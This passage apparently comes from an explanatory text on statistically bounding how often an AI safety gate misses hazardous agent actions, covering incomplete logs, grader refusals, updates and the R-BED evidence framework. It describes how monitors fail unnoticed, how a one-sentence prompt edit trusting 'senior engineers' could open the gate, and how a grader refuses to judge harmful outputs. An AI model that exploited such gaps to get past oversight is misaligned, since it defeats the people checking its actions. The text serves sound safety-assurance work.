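Suppose the gate records only the actions it blocks. The log has 600 entries, and every one is a hazardous action that the gate correctly stopped. Because the log omits any hazardous action the gate let through, it shows 600 successes in an unknown number of demands, although it looks like 600 in 600.

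But a miss is an approved action, so it could never appear in this log, and the detection probability is zero. The chance of a clean log, (1 − p × 0)ⁿ, is 1 for every value of p, and the formula for the limit divides by zero. A gate that stopped all 600 hazardous actions it faced would have the same log as one that faced 6,000 and let 5,400 through.

A log like this helps count demands, since each correct block is a demand. Evidence about misses has to come from other sources, such as incident reports or a second review of approved actions. Recording the approvals as well is only a first step, because s stays at zero until somebody checks them.

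### Uncertainty in the 5% and the 60%

Both percentages come from samples and could be too high. If either is, the limit of 0.83% is too low.

A strict way to allow for this is to use a lower limit for each percentage. The calculation then uses three limits, these two and the upper limit for the pfd, and their chances of being wrong add up, as they did for the filter with an estimated demand rate. To keep the total at 5%, the company can allow each limit a third of that, or 1.67%. This is the *Bonferroni correction*. At this level, 50 hazardous actions in a sample of 1,000 give a share of at least 3.6%, or about 437 demands in the log. Finding 30 of 50 planted cases gives an s of at least 44%. With these values, and 0.0167 in place of 0.05, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.1%.

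This is very cautious, because it assumes that all three estimates are too optimistic at once. Adding the limits for ten surgical complications exaggerated the risk for the same reason. A Bayesian calculation instead averages over the plausible values. With uniform priors for the pfd, the share of hazardous actions and s, the 95% limit is 0.89%, only slightly above the original 0.83%.

The Bayesian calculation also lowers the estimate of s a little, because a clean log is more likely when few misses come to light. With uniform priors, this has about the same effect as removing one of the 30 planted cases that staff found.

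The company later finds that only 250 of the 600 demands came after the gate's last update. The table gives the limits for both counts.

| Treatment of the 5% and the 60% | All 600 demands | 250 demands since the update |
|---|---|---|
| Taken as exact | 0.83% | 2.0% |
| Averaged over plausible values | 0.89% | 2.1% |
| Strict limit for each | 2.1% | 5.1% |

If all 600 demands count, the 1% claim passes or fails depending on the method, so the company should choose the method before it sees the results. If only 250 count, the claim fails under every method. More planted cases would narrow the gap between the methods. If staff had found 300 of 500 planted cases instead of 30 of 50, the strict limit for 600 demands would be 1.7% instead of 2.1%.

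### When the grader refuses to judge

Checking thousands of approved actions by hand is slow, so a company might have an automated grader look for misses. Graders make errors too, and one that is easy to overlook is refusing to judge. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked language models protected by seven safeguards and used an AI grader to judge whether each response was harmful. The grader refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses.

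That is only 3%, but the refusals were concentrated where attacks had succeeded, and a second grader from another developer classified 167 of the 240 responses as harmful. Counting these responses as safe because the first grader had not flagged them would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. For the model with no safeguards, the measured rate would have been 66% instead of 74%.

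A company that uses a grader on its approved actions could have the same problem, because an AI model trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to assess the actions it should flag. Suppose the grader had been asked to check the outcome of all 600 demands and had refused to judge three. The upper limit is 0.50% if those three count as safe and 1.3% if they were all misses. The company can report both figures or have a person look at the three actions, which would take a few minutes.

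A grader that does give an answer can still be wrong. In the same study, one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdict and judged 494 of them harmful. The automated labels agreed on 342 of those 494, or 69%. If a company relied on such a grader to find misses, s would be 0.69, and a 1% claim would take 433 demands. The 69% does not apply directly to other settings, because the grader had wavered or refused on most of the 618 responses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed had only one annotator. By the same measure, the grader in FAR.AI's test had an s of about 0.76. A company has to measure its own grader on the kind of action its gate reviews.

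### When evidence survives an update

In the hypothetical log, the company replaced the reviewing model after 7,000 actions. If the share of hazardous actions stayed at 5%, the old version handled about 350 of the demands and the new one about 250. The new version's limit is 2.0%, so the company cannot claim a limit of 1% for the gate it now uses. It needs another 248 demands without a known miss, which would take about 5,000 more actions.

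The old evidence still counts if an update, such as a new layout for the log, cannot change any of the gate's decisions. A new model or prompt could change any decision, and the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. If someone adds one sentence to the prompt telling the reviewing model to trust requests from senior engineers, the gate might approve any hazardous action that appears to come from one.

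The company can recover much of the old evidence by running the old actions through the new version, but only if developers did not use those actions to adjust the new version. If the company replays only the actions that the old version blocked, it leaves out the hazardous ones that the old version missed, and the new version may well miss them too. Auditors would therefore have to read all 7,000 old actions and pick out the hazardous ones, whether or not the old version blocked them.

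If they find 350 and the new version blocks them all, no miss in the replay can go unnoticed, so s is 1 for these demands. The chance of the combined record is

(1 − p)³⁵⁰ × (1 − 0.6p)²⁵⁰

Setting this to 0.05 gives a limit of 0.60%, so the company can make its 1% claim after all. But a replay of old actions cannot show how the agent would respond to the new version's decisions. When a gate blocks an action, for example, the agent may try another way to do the same thing.

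Updating the agent can also affect the limit, even if the gate stays the same, because it can change the mix of demands. If one kind of hazardous action becomes twice as common among the demands, and no other kind increases by a larger factor, the limit doubles. Evidence also takes longer to collect if the new agent takes fewer hazardous actions. If 1% of its actions are hazardous instead of 5%, collecting the 498 demands needed for a 1% claim takes 49,800 actions instead of 9,960.

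Without a replay, the company could defend a statement like this: "The current version of the gate misses at most 2.0% of hazardous actions, with 95% confidence. This assumes that 5% of the agent's actions are hazardous, that at least 60% of each kind of miss are discovered, that the demands are independent, and that future actions resemble those since the update."

### A proposal for evidence that expires

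The company had hoped for a limit of 1% but now has one of 2.0%. It might be tempted to change the claim to 2% and call the gate safe. *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules that would prevent this. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published it in November 2026 as a specification for deciding whether to deploy an AI system.

Before testing, a company using R-BED sets the highest failure rate it will tolerate. It may call the claim "supported" only if the upper limit is at or below that threshold. If the limit is higher, the claim is "unresolved", which does not count as safe. The hypothetical gate's 1% claim would be unresolved. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the company could not fully deploy the system on an unresolved claim. It could run the system with restrictions if another tested control, outside the AI model, kept the harm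 from reaching anyone.

Srivastava illustrates the rule with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers force the agent to attempt refunds above its limit, and the threshold for the success rate of these attempts is 10%. None of the first 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper limit on the success rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. After the company adds a new control, none of 60 attempts succeeds. The upper limit on the success rate falls to 6.0%, and the claim is supported.

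The length of the test depends on the type of confidence limit as well as the threshold. R-BED gives 29 clean trials as enough for a 10% threshold, which is right for a one-sided limit. The refund example uses two-sided limits, for which 29 clean trials give an upper limit of 11.9%, and it would take 36 to pass. A company needs to choose the type of limit in advance, along with the threshold.

Evidence in R-BED also belongs to a particular configuration of the system. Each piece of evidence has a review date and, where needed, an expiry date, together with a list of the components it depends on and how strongly. When a component changes, a table gives the consequence:

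| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | A person reviews the evidence | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | A person reviews the evidence | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | A person reviews the evidence |

For the hypothetical gate, the evidence depends critically on the reviewing model. Replacing that model would be a major change, so the 350 old demands would no longer support the claim. This agrees with the statistical treatment. R-BED is more lenient than a strict reset after a minor change. The old evidence can then support the existing permission until a deadline for retesting, but it cannot support giving the agent more freedom.

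The weak point is deciding which changes count as minor. The sentence about senior engineers might look like a patch, and for a patch the table only requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. That person would learn little about the pfd from reading the new prompt and much more from a replay. Srivastava describes the table as a set of illustrative defaults and acknowledges that it does not track the cumulative effect of many small patches.

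Other rules in R-BED address unnoticed misses. A claim stays unresolved when its evidence is silence from a part of the system that nobody monitors, and R-BED would classify a log of blocked actions this way. It credits human reviewers only after testers have measured how many planted errors they catch at a realistic workload, as well as their false-alarm rate. Reviewers who decide very quickly and approve almost everything are a warning sign. But R-BED's formula for a record with no failures has no term for s, so its figures of 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials suit forced tests in which testers see every result and are too low for an ordinary log.

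Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, and lists seven hypotheses for other researchers to check, including whether reviewers would agree on the status of a claim and whether companies could afford the record-keeping. A system could satisfy every rule and still be unsafe if the tests behind the record were poor.

### Published targets for AI safeguards

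R-BED leaves each company to choose its own threshold, but no AI developer or research institute appears to have published a maximum pfd for a filter or review gate that others could copy. Standards bodies may have one in drafts that are harder to find.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, comes closest to this subject. A safety case is an assurance case, like the one for the stop-sign recogniser. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI asks for live monitoring with high recall, meaning that it should catch most misaligned actions. The newspaper's summary gives no target figure for recall.

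The guidelines also cover how to investigate and escalate incidents. In a commentary on them, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants an attempt at a forbidden action to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would be statistically valuable, because a record of all attempts is a record of demands on the safeguard.

OpenAI's other safety documents state their standards in words. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of OpenAI's most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of development, in which the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient.

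The numbers that OpenAI does give measure other things. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A monitor could meet this target every time and still miss most dangerous actions, because the 30 minutes start only once a concern has surfaced. In December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed requiring AI companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They suggest measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, which gives a number, but the report mentions no such number for the safeguards.

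The gap may exist partly because the methods are immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that techniques for quantitatively bounding an AI system's behaviour are not yet common or practical for the most advanced systems, though they could one day provide the kind of assurance that jet engines and reactors have.

When researchers propose a number, it is usually for a whole system. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) drafts a case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants to show that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The claim covers any updates in that period, so a log of past demands alone could not establish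 it. The draft argues only that RobotCorp could make the case once it has put certain controls in place and gathered the evidence, not that the agent is already safe to deploy.

A target for the whole system does not translate directly into one for a gate. Suppose the hypothetical gate faced 600 demands in three months and missed 1% of them, letting through about six hazardous actions. To keep the chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000, no more than about one miss in 60,000 could lead to such harm. The company would need other safeguards behind the gate, and evidence about those too.

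Without a published target, a company can derive its own from the number of misses it can accept. A pfd of 1% means about six misses in every 12,000 actions. If the company could accept only one miss in 120,000 actions, or 6,000 demands, the pfd would have to be below 0.017%. Showing this with s at 60% takes 29,956 demands without a known miss, fifty times as many as the log contains.
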